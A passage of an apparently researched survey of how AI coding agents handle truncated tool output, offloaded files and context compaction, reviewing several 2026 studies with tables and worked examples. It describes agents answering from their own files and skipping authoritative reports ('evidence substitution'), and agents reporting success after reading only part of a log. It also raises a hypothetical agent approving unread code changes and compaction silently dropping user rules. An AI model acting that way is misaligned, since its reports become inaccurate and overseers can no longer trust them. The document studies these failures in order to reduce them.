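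That would matter a great deal, because the obvious next step for an agent that has seen part of a source file is to look up the function it needs. After a truncated test run, the agent may already have the result at the end, or it may have to run the tests again before it can search anything. The two groups would then differ even if the advice had no effect on the models. Ahmad and colleagues also used a modified SWE-agent that truncates long observations, so SWE-agent's standard limit and notice may not have applied. The runs are public and Kumar and Pandey have released their search patterns, so someone could settle this by sorting the 518 cases by tool.

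A narrower query may also fail to find what was missing, and Kumar and Pandey point out that their data don't show whether it did. Only one agent ended its run immediately after a notice with advice, and none repeated the identical command. The other 107 agents in that group did something else. Some had probably seen enough already, and others may have assumed the missing part was unimportant. The classification can't separate these cases.

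Ahmad and colleagues built the collection as training data and removed runs with repeated tool errors, as well as every run that reached its step limit or that the harness stopped early, even if the agent had fixed the bug. The sample would therefore exclude an agent that kept rereading a long log until it ran out of steps, and might exclude one like the agent that charles watched struggling with a truncated diff. Kumar and Pandey acknowledge that very long output may be more common than their figures suggest. The effect on the 76.9% is less clear, because an agent that repeats itself without making progress may well narrow its query every time.

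### The logs with no second page

Petrova and colleagues studied their own middleware, a program that sits between coding agents and services such as code hosts and issue trackers. Agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI connect to it through MCP. When a result exceeds the token budget, the middleware returns the first chunk and lets the agent request the others.

Long results were much more common here than in the coding runs. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, results were too long for 28% of requests for the changes in a merge request (a proposed set of code edits) and 37% of requests for epics, the large work items in a project tracker. Yet Petrova and colleagues found no request for a second chunk.

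They don't say how many responses exceeded the budget, so the zero is hard to interpret. After zero events in *n* opportunities, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. With 30 over-budget responses, agents might still paginate up to 10% of the time, while with 3,000 the limit would be 0.1%.

Another doubt is that Petrova and colleagues may have missed some requests, because they looked for an explicit cursor, a token that marks a position in a list of results. The middleware's documentation, meteora-pro's *Format Pipeline*, says that a newer method, in which the agent writes `chunk: 2`, replaced the cursor. The documentation has no date, so it is unclear which method the agents in the logs had.

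The documented design also gives agents good reasons to stop after the first chunk. That chunk contains the items that the middleware ranks as most valuable, followed by an index of the other chunks. In meteora-pro's example, the agent receives 15 of 52 changed files, and the index lists the folders containing the other 37. The index ends with "You may not need all chunks." This is sensible advice for an agent looking for one file, but it could lead an agent reviewing the whole merge request to approve changes it hasn't read.

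The middleware treats job logs differently, giving 30% of the space to the beginning and 70% to the end, and favouring lines that contain words such as `ERROR` or `panic`. If the matching ignores case, the middleware would probably have kept the compiler error at line 1,900 of the build log.

In an appendix, Petrova and colleagues compare their results with two collections of Claude Code logs from other teams, covering 689 and 221 sessions. Some findings about file searches held up. The comparison could not test the finding that agents never requested a second page, because the other teams shared only summary statistics about file searches. Petrova and colleagues write that nobody has verified this finding outside their own middleware, so the title *Agents Don't Paginate* is broader than the evidence supports.

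The studies may disagree partly because they classify the same behavior differently. If an agent receives a long list of issues and asks again for only the open ones, Petrova and colleagues would record no pagination, while Kumar and Pandey would record a narrower query. But Petrova and colleagues also write that agents went straight on to their next reasoning or editing step after a truncated response, which, taken literally, rules out narrower queries too. They give no counts of what the agents did next, so the disagreement over narrower queries remains unresolved.

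### What the first page has to contain

If agents read only the first page, its contents matter a lot. Petrova and colleagues tested whether putting search results in a better order would help, using SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 tasks like those in SWE-bench Lite. For each task, a program searched the project with `grep` for words from the bug report and listed up to 50 files. The needed file was the one the human programmer had changed to fix the bug.

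`grep` listed the needed file first in 24.2% of tasks, barely better than a random order at 22.6%. Sorting the files by how well their paths matched the words in the bug report raised this to 35.0%. Adding four more signals, such as file age and folder depth, lowered it to 30.2%.

The researchers then gave the lists to five models and asked which file most likely contained the relevant code. They used 100 tasks in which the list included the needed file. Keyword sorting put that file first in 70% to 72% of these tasks, up from 50%, but the models' accuracy barely changed. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 94.0% to 93.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 2.2 points and GLM-5.1 fell by 2.8. None of the changes was statistically significant. Sorting didn't help even the two smaller models, which had plenty of room to improve because they scored only 69% to 76% on long lists.

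Petrova and colleagues conclude that it matters whether the needed file is on the first page, but that its rank there makes little difference. The claim about rank has decent support, with one large reservation. The prompt told the models that the needed file was in the list and that they should ignore the order. An agent in ordinary work has no such assurance and might stop at the first plausible file.

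The first half is mostly common sense, since an agent can't pick a file from a list that doesn't include it. The experiment never tested this, because every list contained the answer. It also involved very little cutting. With at most 50 files and a budget of 8,000 tokens, paths could average 160 tokens each before any had to be cut.

The needed file was missing from the candidates in 221 of the 500 tasks, so no sorting method could have put it on the first page in more than 55.8% of tasks. One missing file, `conf/global_settings.py` in the Django project, had no word in common with the bug report. In such a case a second page wouldn't help, and the agent needs a different search. The 50-file cap, which applied to 136 of the 500 searches, may explain some of the other misses. A needed file in 51st place would count as missing even though a second page would have shown it.

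Keyword sorting also failed in about 14% of tasks, where no candidate's path matched any word in the report. The program gave every file a score of zero and returned an empty list. One of these searches had found just two files, and the needed one was first. An agent would have had good reason to conclude that the search had found nothing. The researchers fixed this by using the original order whenever all the scores were zero.

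### Asking for page two or searching again

A job log shows how each action can go wrong. Suppose a program is meant to import 12 customer files and writes a 2,000-line log, `import.log`, which the agent reads 500 lines at a time. The log has a line beginning with `imported` for each file that was imported successfully. Line 1,340 reads `customers_07.csv skipped: unsupported encoding`, and the last line is `Import finished`. The agent has read only the first 500 lines, which show no problems, and has to report whether all 12 files were imported.

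| Next step | What the agent sees | What it may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing more | All 12 files were imported |
| Page 2 | Lines 501–1,000, no problems | The rest is probably fine too |
| Pages 2, 3 and 4 | Everything, including line 1,340 | Nothing, if it notices the line |
| `grep -i error import.log` | No matches | Nothing went wrong |
| `tail -n 20 import.log` | `Import finished` | All 12 files were imported |
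| `grep -c '^imported' import.log` | 11 | Nothing, if it knows to expect 12 |

The search for "error" is arguably the most dangerous of these. An agent that searches the whole log and finds nothing will probably be sure of its answer, while one that stops after page one at least has a reason for doubt. But the log may describe a failure in other words, as in the build log example. Narrowing therefore works well for finding one item but badly for showing that there are no others. An agent can show that by reading every page or by counting successes. Counting takes far less reading and doesn't require guessing how the program words its failures.

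An agent that requests every page of a log in order can still miss lines if the log changes between requests. Suppose the agent reads lines 1 to 500, and the system then deletes the oldest 100 lines. When the agent asks for lines 501 to 1,000, it gets what used to be lines 601 to 1,100 and never sees the original lines 501 to 600.

Cursors can avoid this if the server ties them to a particular entry. Under the pagination rules in Model Context Protocol (2026), the server sets the length of each page, and the program requesting the pages must not assume a fixed size. If a response includes a `nextCursor`, there are more entries, even when a page of 40 follows a page of 50 and might look like the end of the list. The cursor is also opaque (its text means nothing to the agent), so the agent can't use it to skip to the last page or work out how many entries are left.

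Each extra page requires another model query. Kumar and Pandey found that the number of turns, each consisting of a query and the resulting action, explained 84% of the variation in the cost of a run (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of observations explained 4%. Turns would explain some of the variation in any case, since a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its turns. But in their data, a run with twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much, because each query includes the earlier history. Small pages can therefore make a run more expensive if the agent reads them all.

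### Advice in the notice

Notices differ in the action they recommend. LangChain's *TOO_LARGE_TOOL_MSG* gives the path of a saved file and recommends reading it in parts by setting a starting line and a limit. Its example requests the first 100 lines, some of which the agent has already seen in the preview. The file viewer with the `grep -n` advice recommends searching. squackit, a small tool for reading code, recommends both. Its notice gives the number of missing lines, then adds "Use lines='N-M' to see a range, or match='keyword' to filter."

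Offering both seems best, because the harness doesn't know whether the agent wants one item or the whole list. For the import log, the notice could also explain when each action is appropriate:

```
[Showing lines 1-500 of 2,000. Full log: import.log.
To find one item, search the file. To confirm that nothing
failed, read the remaining lines or count the successes.]
```

The advice also has to reach the model as advice, which goose's *fix* was meant to ensure. Neither study shows whether wording like this would make agents more accurate. To find out, researchers would have to give agents the same truncated outputs with randomly chosen notices, then check both the agents' next commands and their final answers.

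## A simulator report the agent did not open

An agent that doesn't fetch the rest of a long result may get its answer from another source, such as a smaller file it created itself. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) observed this in agents that used a chemistry simulator. When the harness saved the simulator's report to a file, three GPT models often left it unopened and answered from their own file. Both files usually held the correct value, but the agents often copied it wrongly from theirs.

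### Why harnesses offload output

Harnesses offload long output because agents seem to need little of it. In the benchmark runs analysed in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents later used an average of 27% of the tokens in their tool output, and they used nothing from 36% of the outputs. A line counts as used only if the agent later mentions a value from it, such as a path or a number. The share actually used is probably higher, because a line like "all tests passed" can be useful without the agent repeating it.

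LangChain's Deep Agents replaces any tool result over 20,000 tokens with a file path and the first 10 lines (Curme and Daugherty, *Context Management for Deep Agents*, 2026). The harness in *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) saves the output of every shell command, even when it is short enough to show in full.

In *Dynamic context discovery*, Katz reports that saving long output to files led to fewer unnecessary summaries of the conversation in Cursor, but gives no figures for accuracy. The article's 46.9% reduction in tokens comes from moving tool descriptions, not command output, into files. Curme and Daugherty advise developers to test whether their agents can recover a specific detail after the harness moves it out of the context.

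### The experiment

PHREEQC simulates the chemistry of water, and the same input always produces the same numbers. The agent writes an input file describing the problem, such as a solution and the acid to add to it, runs the simulator and looks up the requested quantity in the results. It then writes the letter of its answer to a file, all within 24 steps. PHREEQC's reports can reach 846,800 characters.

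Zhang and colleagues started with 200 multiple-choice questions and re-ran the simulation for each. They dropped 42 questions with defects such as missing units or an unstable result, which left 158. The wrong options typically differ from the right one only in the last digit, so estimating doesn't help. Without the simulator, no model answered more than 46.2% correctly.

The main comparison has two conditions. In the inline condition, the harness pastes the report into the tool result and cuts the middle out of anything over 100,000 characters. In the index condition, the model gets a list of the report's sections with their starting lines, and has to open the file to read any of them.

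The agent can also have PHREEQC write chosen quantities to a separate file, with more digits than in the report. The report gives quantities to the same precision as the answer options.

### Item 121

One question asks for the pH of pure water after a small addition of sulfuric acid. The options are A 2.750, B 2.751, C 2.748 and D 2.745. GPT-5.1 set up the simulation correctly and asked for a file of its own, `sel.out`. The run produced these two files:

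| File | Contents chosen by | Size | pH |
|---|---|---|---|
| `result.out` | PHREEQC | 6,957 bytes | 2.751 |
| `sel.out` | The agent | 315 bytes | 2.75065 |

The index listed a section of the report starting at line 118, and the pH was on line 120. The agent never opened the report. It read `sel.out`, truncated 2.75065 to 2.750 and answered A. Rounding to three decimals would have given 2.751, the correct answer. When the report was shown inline, the same model answered B.

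Zhang and colleagues call this behaviour *evidence substitution*. The agent leaves the tool's standard report unopened and answers from output that it defined itself. All seven harnesses whose limits were compared earlier would have shown the 6,957-byte report in full, so its length can't explain why the agent didn't open it.

### Computed, seen and used

An agent may give a wrong letter because it simulated the wrong thing, never saw the right value or misused it. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues re-ran all 11,007 simulator calls from 5,773 agent runs. They could compare the new report with the original in 5,009 runs. The two were identical in 4,971 of these and differed only in line order in the other 38.

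They also searched everything the simulator had returned to the agent. For the 137 questions with numeric answers, this gave them three rates:

- *p* is the share of runs in which the agent's own simulation printed the correct value.
- *s* is the share of those runs in which the agent saw that value.
- *c* is the share of runs with the value in view in which the agent chose the correct option.

The agent can also answer correctly without having seen the value, by guessing or picking the nearest option. If *u* is the share of runs in which this happens, then

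accuracy = *p* × *s* × *c* + *u*.

In the run on item 121, the agent computed and saw the value but didn't use it correctly. These are the overall rates for GPT-5.2:

| Condition | Computed (*p*) | Seen (*s*) | Used (*c*) | Product | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline | 0.650 | 0.966 | 0.953 | 0.598 | 67.7% |
| Index | 0.625 | 0.907 | 0.824 | 0.467 | 58.0% |

The products are lower than the reported accuracies because they leave out *u* and cover only the numeric questions. In the inline run, 0.598 × 137 gives about 82 correct answers, but the reported 67.7% of all 158 questions is 107. The other 25 were either numeric questions that the agent answered correctly without seeing the value or some of the 21 questions that ask for something else, such as the name of a mineral. The same calculation for the index gives about 64 and 92, a difference of 28.

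The product falls by 13 points, mostly because of *c*. Changing only *c* from 0.953 to 0.824 would lower the product to 0.517, a drop of 8 points. The simulations themselves were almost as good as before.

The fall in *s* also has to do with the agents' own files. In 7 of the GPT-5.2 runs with the index, the agent computed the value but never saw it, and in 6 of those it had skipped the report. In such cases, the agent's own file usually contained a different quantity, such as the logarithm of the one in the question.

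This method needs no human or AI judge, but because it matches numbers, it can mistake one quantity for another with the same value. The researchers read 58 numeric runs by hand and agreed with the automatic label in 52.

They also read 24 cases in which GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 had answered correctly inline but wrongly with the index. In 15 of them the agent had failed to compute the value, which can happen in either condition and roughly cancels out over many runs. So item 121 illustrates the average loss well, but it isn't typical of the individual questions that an agent gets wrong only with the index.

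### Models that skipped the report, and what it cost them

The next table shows how four models behaved with the index. The third column covers runs in which the agent saw a number that rounds to the correct option but truncates to a wrong one. The last column is the percentage-point difference in accuracy from inline delivery.

| Model | Skipped the report | Chose the truncated option | Change in accuracy |
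|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 26 of 35 | −7.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.0% | 19 of 27 | −11.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.8% | 15 of 31 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.5% | 1 of 35 | −0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 also lost almost nothing (0.6 points), though the researchers didn't have the full logs needed to count how often it skipped the report. The evidence for GPT-5.1's loss is statistically strong. For GPT-5.2, the 95% interval for the loss is 0.9 to 14.9 points, and the result is no longer significant after correcting for the five models tested.

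Sonnet read its own files in 63% of runs, about as often as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Making these extra files was harmless because Sonnet usually opened the report as well and almost never cut digits.

GPT-5.4 skipped the report in four runs out of ten, yet its score didn't change. Its simulations happened to print the correct value more often with the index (80.0%) than inline (73.7%), which offset the answers it lost by misusing that value. A developer who compared only the final scores would have concluded that offloading was harmless.

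GPT-5.4 behaved the same way on a version of the questions without answer options. It skipped the report on 97 of 145 questions and read its own file every time. In 87 of those 97 cases, its answer had more digits than the report prints. This had little effect on its score, because the grader accepted any value within a small tolerance. Outside a test with options one digit apart, 2.75065 would usually be a good answer. Skipping the report therefore occurs in more settings than the loss in accuracy does.

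*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same questions, found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse with an index and attributed this to trouble navigating the report. The new logs make that unlikely, since only one of the 30 losses that the researchers read by hand involved a wrong section. Poor navigation fits Gemini 3 Flash better. On 80 of the 158 questions, that model ran out of steps before answering when it had the index, compared with 33 when the report was inline.

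The index also reduced input tokens by only 6% for GPT-5.2 and 13% for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Most of the reports were short enough to paste in, and reading from files took GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 about two extra steps per question.

### The same simulation, continued twice

In the main comparison, the agent wrote a new simulation in every run. The inline prompt told it to read files only if necessary, while the index prompt told it to read them. Either the changing simulations or the different instructions could have affected the result.

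Zhang and colleagues therefore took GPT-5.2's inline run on each numeric question and stopped it just after the first successful simulation, before the model saw the result. This worked for 131 questions. They continued each run three times with the report inline and three times with the index, using the same instructions for both. The agent could read files and answer, but it couldn't run another simulation.

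The model answered correctly in 280 of 393 continuations with the report inline (71.2%) and in 243 of 393 with the index (61.8%), a loss of 9.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). On the 84 questions where the saved report definitely contained the correct value, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.7%. This is the paper's strongest evidence that how the report is delivered causes the loss, though it covers only one model.

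### Naming the right file

The researchers then tried three remedies. In the first, they told the agent that the authoritative values were in `result.out`, and that it should copy them exactly and not answer from its own files. In the second, they explained how to round and told the agent not to truncate, but named no file. The third, called Hybrid, added no instruction. It pasted in any report of up to 100,000 characters and gave an index only for longer ones.

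| Condition | GPT-5.2: skipped | Used (*c*) | Accuracy | GPT-5.1: skipped | Used (*c*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, new run | 57.0% | 83.5% | 63.3% | 48.7% | 89.3% | 53.8% |
| Index and rounding rule | 55.1% | 81.5% | 59.5% | 45.9% | 81.8% | 56.6% |
| Index and named file | 0.0% | 98.8% | 66.8% | 1.6% | 99.2% | 61.7% |
| Hybrid | 5.3% | 94.9% | 67.9% | 1.1% | 98.5% | 61.8% |
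| Inline | 0.0% | 95.3% | 67.7% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 65.8% |

Naming the file got both models to go back to reading the report, and they almost always answered correctly once they had seen the value. GPT-5.4 also improved, to 81.6%, about eight points above its score either inline or with the plain index. The rounding rule did not help. Even when explicitly told not to truncate, GPT-5.2 chose the truncated option in 17 of 25 relevant runs and GPT-5.1 in 14 of 19.

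Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss comes from the choice of file, not just from rounding errors. That is convincing for GPT-5.1, which would still have lost 8.5 points if truncated answers had counted as correct. For GPT-5.2, the same adjustment shrinks the loss from 8.4 points to 2.8, so most of its loss came from truncated digits. Instructing these models to round didn't make them do it. A model that rounded reliably could probably have used its own file without much harm, as Sonnet did.

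It is also unclear which part of the successful instruction mattered, because its only wording named the right file, gave a reason and ruled out the other files. Ruling out the others may have been important, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 answered correctly in only 3 of the 12 inline and Hybrid runs where they saw both the report's number and a longer one that truncates to a wrong option.

Hybrid is the more practical remedy for most harnesses because it requires no knowledge of the tool. Several commercial harnesses already work this way, offloading only output above a size limit, so their users should see less of this problem than the index figures suggest, at least with short reports.

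### Other experiments on offloading

Three other 2026 studies measured what happens when a harness keeps text in files, with mixed results.

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and harness on 116 questions about long chat histories. The harness either returned search results directly or wrote them to a file. With keyword search (`grep`), writing the results to a file lowered accuracy in nine combinations and left one unchanged, for an average loss of 11 points. With vector search, which looks for passages of similar meaning, it raised accuracy in five combinations and lowered it in five, and the average change was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues cite only the nine losses with keyword search, which makes writing results to a file look worse than it does in the full data.

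GPT-5.4 in Codex dropped the most, from 93.1% to 55.2%. In the researchers' own harness, it fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, so the model alone can't explain the drop. Sen and colleagues suggest that agents sometimes fail to open the file and use it, but they didn't trace individual runs to check. Their scores also vary for reasons unrelated to files. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 76.7% in one experiment and 94.0% in another under apparently identical conditions, a gap larger than most of the losses.

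*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) tested models on database queries, either giving them the description of the database in the prompt or making them look it up in files. Looking it up raised accuracy by 2.7 points for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and lowered it by 7.7 points for open models. Results for the open models varied widely, from a loss of 21.9 points for Qwen3 32B to a gain of 0.5 for Llama 4 Scout.

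GPT-5.2 gained 1.8 points in that study, although it lost accuracy with PHREEQC. One plausible reason is that the agent had no second version of the database description to use instead, so it had to open the files, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that replaced old tool results with short stubs as the context filled up. In one version the original text was permanently lost, while in the other the agent could retrieve it with a tool called `recall_event`. The two versions were compared in 32 settings, covering four open-weight models, two coding benchmarks and four context window sizes. The version with recall did better in 15 settings, worse in 14 and the same in 3, with an average difference of −0.36 points.

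Agents hardly ever used the tool, and in 36 of the 64 settings that offered it, they never called it. The small Nemotron-3 30B model with the smallest window used it most, about four times per Terminal-Bench task, but still scored 3.4 points lower than without it. This low use resembles the absence of requests for further pages in Petrova and colleagues' logs. A coding agent can often reread a file or repeat a command instead of recalling the old result, so low use doesn't necessarily mean that the agents were careless.

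### Build logs and test reports

In most of the PHREEQC runs, the agent's own file was accurate, and careful rounding would have been enough to answer correctly. When an agent works on software, a file it makes for itself can leave out the one fact that matters. Suppose it runs a project's tests like this:

```
pytest > full.log
grep FAILED full.log > failures.txt
```

One of the test files tries to import a module that doesn't exist. pytest labels this `ERROR`, not `FAILED`, and by default stops without running any tests, so `failures.txt` is empty. An agent that reads only `failures.txt` will believe that every test passed. A rule to read the file more carefully would not help. The closest parallel in the experiment is the agent whose own file held the wrong quantity.

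A file like this can also be out of date. PHREEQC overwrites the agent's file when it runs again, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) manual. But if the agent edits the code and repeats only the `pytest` command, `failures.txt` still describes the previous version of the code.

How often coding agents make this mistake is unknown. The experiment covers one simulator and a handful of closed models. The GPT models ran without a reasoning-effort setting and the Claude models without extended thinking, so they might make it less often when they reason for longer. Many commands don't produce a standard report that an agent could skip. An agent is also often right to save a long log and search it.

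Naming an authoritative source should also work in software projects, but someone has to choose the right source for each question. For test results, it may be the XML file that pytest writes when run with `--junitxml`. That file lists the outcome of each test, and the outcomes are easier to count there than in the printed log. To find out whether a program was built, checking the program file itself, including its date, is better than reading a log or a summary. A project's instructions to the agent could name these sources in a line or two.

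Developers can also look for evidence substitution directly. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking which file the agent read before it answered. A harness that logs every file access could do this automatically and flag any run where the agent reports on the tests without opening `full.log`. `grep` also reads that file, so the log would have to distinguish commands that process the file from those that show its contents to the model.

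## Long runs in which earlier output is summarised away

An agent can read the right line of a file and still lose it later in a long run. After compaction replaces the early part of the run with a summary, the agent knows that part mainly through the summary. A file it read at step 10 may be reduced to half a sentence by step 100, or left out entirely.

### How compaction works

Most harnesses start compaction when the token count crosses a threshold. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex then sends the whole conversation to the model with a fixed instruction to summarise it. Afterwards it shows the user a warning that long conversations and repeated compaction may reduce accuracy. Gemini CLI does much the same, and the user can set the percentage of the context window at which compaction starts.

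*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that in Cline, another coding agent, the model can also request a summary itself. This only works if the model makes the request. In *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave agents a tool for erasing old steps, but Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often continued the task instead of using it. In one run, Claude continued even after an explicit instruction to use only the erasing tool.

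Harnesses rarely summarise everything. In the OpenHands layout that *MemGym* (2026) copies, the beginning of the conversation and the most recent steps stay unchanged, and a model summarises the rest. OpenHands also keeps the raw record, so a developer can replay the session, but the agent continues from the summary. OpenCode first removes old tool output and then has a separate agent, which can run on a cheaper model, write the summary.

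Terminus 2 has a more elaborate procedure. A sample trajectory published with the harness shows it on a tiny task, creating a file called `hello.txt`. The agent has made a test directory and two test files when compaction begins:

1. The model writes a summary of what it has done, what it has learned, which problems it met and what remains.
2. The harness opens a new conversation containing the original task, the summary and the current terminal screen. It tells the model that it is taking over from another agent and must ask at least five questions that the summary doesn't answer.
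3. The earlier agent answers the questions.
4. The new agent continues with the summary and the answers. It can't ask anything else.

The questions can recover a detail before the old history is discarded. Gemini CLI adds a turn for the same purpose, in which the model checks its summary for critical omissions. Both methods depend on the model recognising what will matter later.

### How a guess becomes a fact

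*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of compaction in coding agents, describes a summary as a prediction of what the rest of the session will need. A summary also rewords the text it replaces, which can change which points seem settled and how much caution seems necessary.

The Terminus 2 sample contains small examples of this. The summary describes an attempt to list and verify the new files, but the trajectory has no such command. One answer reports that there were no errors, although the three commands had simply printed nothing. Another restates the task as creating `hello.txt` in `/app/`, a location that the user never mentioned. The sample appears to come from the harness's automated tests, with replies that a developer probably scripted, so it isn't evidence of how real models summarise. The new agent could have caught the invented check in this case because all three commands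 were still on the screen, but it couldn't have done so after a hundred commands.

Doubt can disappear over several rounds of summarising. Suppose an agent sees a test fail and thinks, "`test_search` may be failing because the search index is old." The first summary shortens this to "`test_search` fails because of an old index", and the second to "one unrelated test failure". Nobody has checked the index, but an agent that reads only the second summary has no reason to check it.

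Rules can vanish altogether. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested whether three task rules survived repeated compaction. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. If each compaction had removed a third of the remaining rules, the expected number left after ten would be

3 × (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05,

but about one survived. To get from two rules to one over the next nine compactions, each has to keep a fraction *q* with *q*⁹ = 1/2, which gives *q* ≈ 0.93. The first summary therefore did far more damage than any later one, losing about 33% of the rules compared with roughly 7% each time afterwards. A harness that copies the user's rules word for word into the first summary should avoid much of this loss.

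None of the compaction strategies in these experiments consistently did better than the model's default summary, even when the harness saved the full earlier context to disk. Starting compaction at 380,000 tokens rather than 160,000 also barely changed task performance for the two models with million-token windows. These findings are compatible with compaction losing rules, because a benchmark that tests only the finished code would not reveal that the agent had forgotten an instruction to leave the production database alone.

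### Meta-Task's 47.3%

In *Meta-Task*, Pan, He and colleagues (2026) attributed 69 of 146 failed runs (47.3%) to "context compaction loss", in which the agent lost a constraint or its history of errors to a summary and then submitted a wrong solution. The next most common category, flawed self-verification, accounted for 32.9%. They had fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 3,221 trajectories and run it three times on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Terminus 2, where it passed 31.8% of the time. They inspected the failures by hand after excluding infrastructure errors and timeouts.

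If the 146 runs were independent, the 95% interval for the 47.3% would be about 39% to 55%. The uncertainty is larger because the same task can appear up to three times. Pan and colleagues also don't report how many people labelled the runs or how often they agreed, and each run received only one label.

Compaction was unusually frequent because the model could take in at most 37,888 tokens, about a seventh of GPT-5.3-Codex's window. The model was also trained mainly on short runs, with a median of 16 turns, so it probably had little practice continuing from a summary. The 47.3% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for current commercial agents.

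Success fell from 54% in runs without compaction to 31% with one or two compactions and 14% with six or more. Some of that decline would occur even with perfect summaries, since hard tasks take longer and so cause more compactions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends blaming compaction for an individual failure only when the saved trajectory supports it. Although one failed run had 32 compactions, Pan and colleagues attributed it to an exhausted step budget, because the agent never managed to write a file that was valid in both languages the task required.

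Pan and colleagues illustrate compaction loss with a task called dna-assembly, in which the agent had to design primers, short pieces of DNA. After 221 steps and 11 compactions, it submitted a sequence containing `NNN`. In genetics, N stands for any base, but the test accepted only the letters A, T, C and G. The researchers conclude that the agent had lost this rule through repeated compaction.

That is plausible, but in the sample Terminus 2 trajectory, the harness passes on the original task word for word. If it did so in this run too, a rule in the instructions would still have been in view at step 221, and the agent would have overlooked it rather than lost it. If the rule came from something the agent read or worked out during the run, a summary could easily have dropped it. The published account of the run does not show where the rule appeared.

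The method that Zhang and colleagues used with the chemistry simulator could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would stop a run just before compaction, then continue it several times from the summary and several times from the full history. This is feasible even with the same base model, because other researchers have run it with a 122,000-token window.

### The same program written twice

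Compaction can also erase the record of what has already failed. *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on a task called winning-avg-corewars. The task is based on Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer, and the agent has to write a warrior that beats several opponents.

At step 21 the agent reached its context limit and the harness compressed the history. At step 22 the agent noted that its warrior was failing against an opponent called stone, and wrote a new warrior, Omni. It hit the limit again at step 23. At step 24 it announced a new strategy and wrote Omni 2, the same program as Omni. The run eventually timed out.

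The evidence that compaction caused the repetition is stronger here than in dna-assembly, because the repetition came immediately after a summary and the two programs can be compared. The agent's context window also held only 40,960 tokens. The agent reached that limit twice within three steps, so the summary and the next output must have filled most of the window.

Cheng and colleagues examined their 32-billion-parameter model's failures in three evaluation runs by hand and sorted them into four types, with one example of each. They give no counts, so this case, which is a single run, doesn't show how common the problem is. Models also repeat themselves when no earlier output has been summarised away. In another of the paper's examples, an agent stuck in a terminal prompt kept sending the same key sequences until it ran out of time.

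The agent could have avoided the repetition by saving each warrior and its scores to a file. Before testing a new program, it could then have compared it with all the old ones, including any the summary had left out.

### Deleting, masking and summarising

A harness can shorten history without asking a model to rewrite it. Suppose the agent ran `pytest` and got 60 lines of output, one of them a failure. Later in the run, it might see one of these:

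| Method | What remains of the step |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing |
| Masking | The command `pytest` and "Previous 60 lines omitted" |
| Summarising | "Ran the tests, one unrelated failure" |

Deletion may make the agent believe it never ran the tests. Masking replaces the output with a placeholder but keeps the command and the agent's reasoning, so the agent knows something is missing and how to get it back. A summary keeps more information, but it can be wrong, and nothing in the text shows which part is wrong.

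Xiao and colleagues compared deletion with summarising in AgentDiet, a system that shortens each long step soon after it happens. They tested it on a coding agent using Claude 4 Sonnet, with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. AgentDiet did not shorten the two most recent steps or any step of 500 tokens or fewer. The costs in the table are relative to the unmodified agent.

| Treatment of long steps | Passed | Agent's cost | Cost with the reducer | Average steps |
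|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 65% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 39.7 |
| Delete everything | 58% | 0.655 | 0.655 | 45.4 |
| Delete 75% at random | 64% | 0.794 | 0.794 | 45.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku shortens | 60% | 0.652 | 0.800 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5 mini shortens | 65% | 0.707 | 0.784 | 38.9 |

Kumar and Pandey compare plain deletion, at 58%, with what they call the best learned reducer, at 60%, and wonder why a language model adds so little. That reducer, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was best only in the agent's own cost. It had the lowest pass rate of the five models tried, while GPT-5 mini matched the unmodified agent. The comparison also leaves out the reducer's own fee, and with that included, deletion saved 34.5% and Haiku only 20%.

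Kumar and Pandey attribute the small gap to the small size of most observations, which leaves a clever method little to preserve. That can't be the whole explanation, because AgentDiet only altered steps longer than 500 tokens. Xiao and colleagues offer a better explanation, that the agent made more tool calls to recover what it had lost. Deletion added almost six steps to the average run, and the experiment capped runs at 50 steps. Some of the additional failures may therefore have occurred because the agent ran out of steps while rereading files. With only 100 tasks, the seven-point difference could also be partly chance.

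When a model shortens command output, it can keep what the agent needs now and drop details the agent will need later. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, GPT-5 mini cut a test report from 1,995 tokens to 259, keeping the one failing test and replacing the rest with "individual test lines omitted; mostly PASSED". That was enough to fix the failure, but an agent that later needed to know whether a particular test had run would have to run it again.

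In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared masking with summarising on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using SWE-agent. Masking hid observations older than ten turns. Summarising also kept the last ten turns, and condensed earlier turns 21 at a time. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the cost per task.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summarising |
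|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
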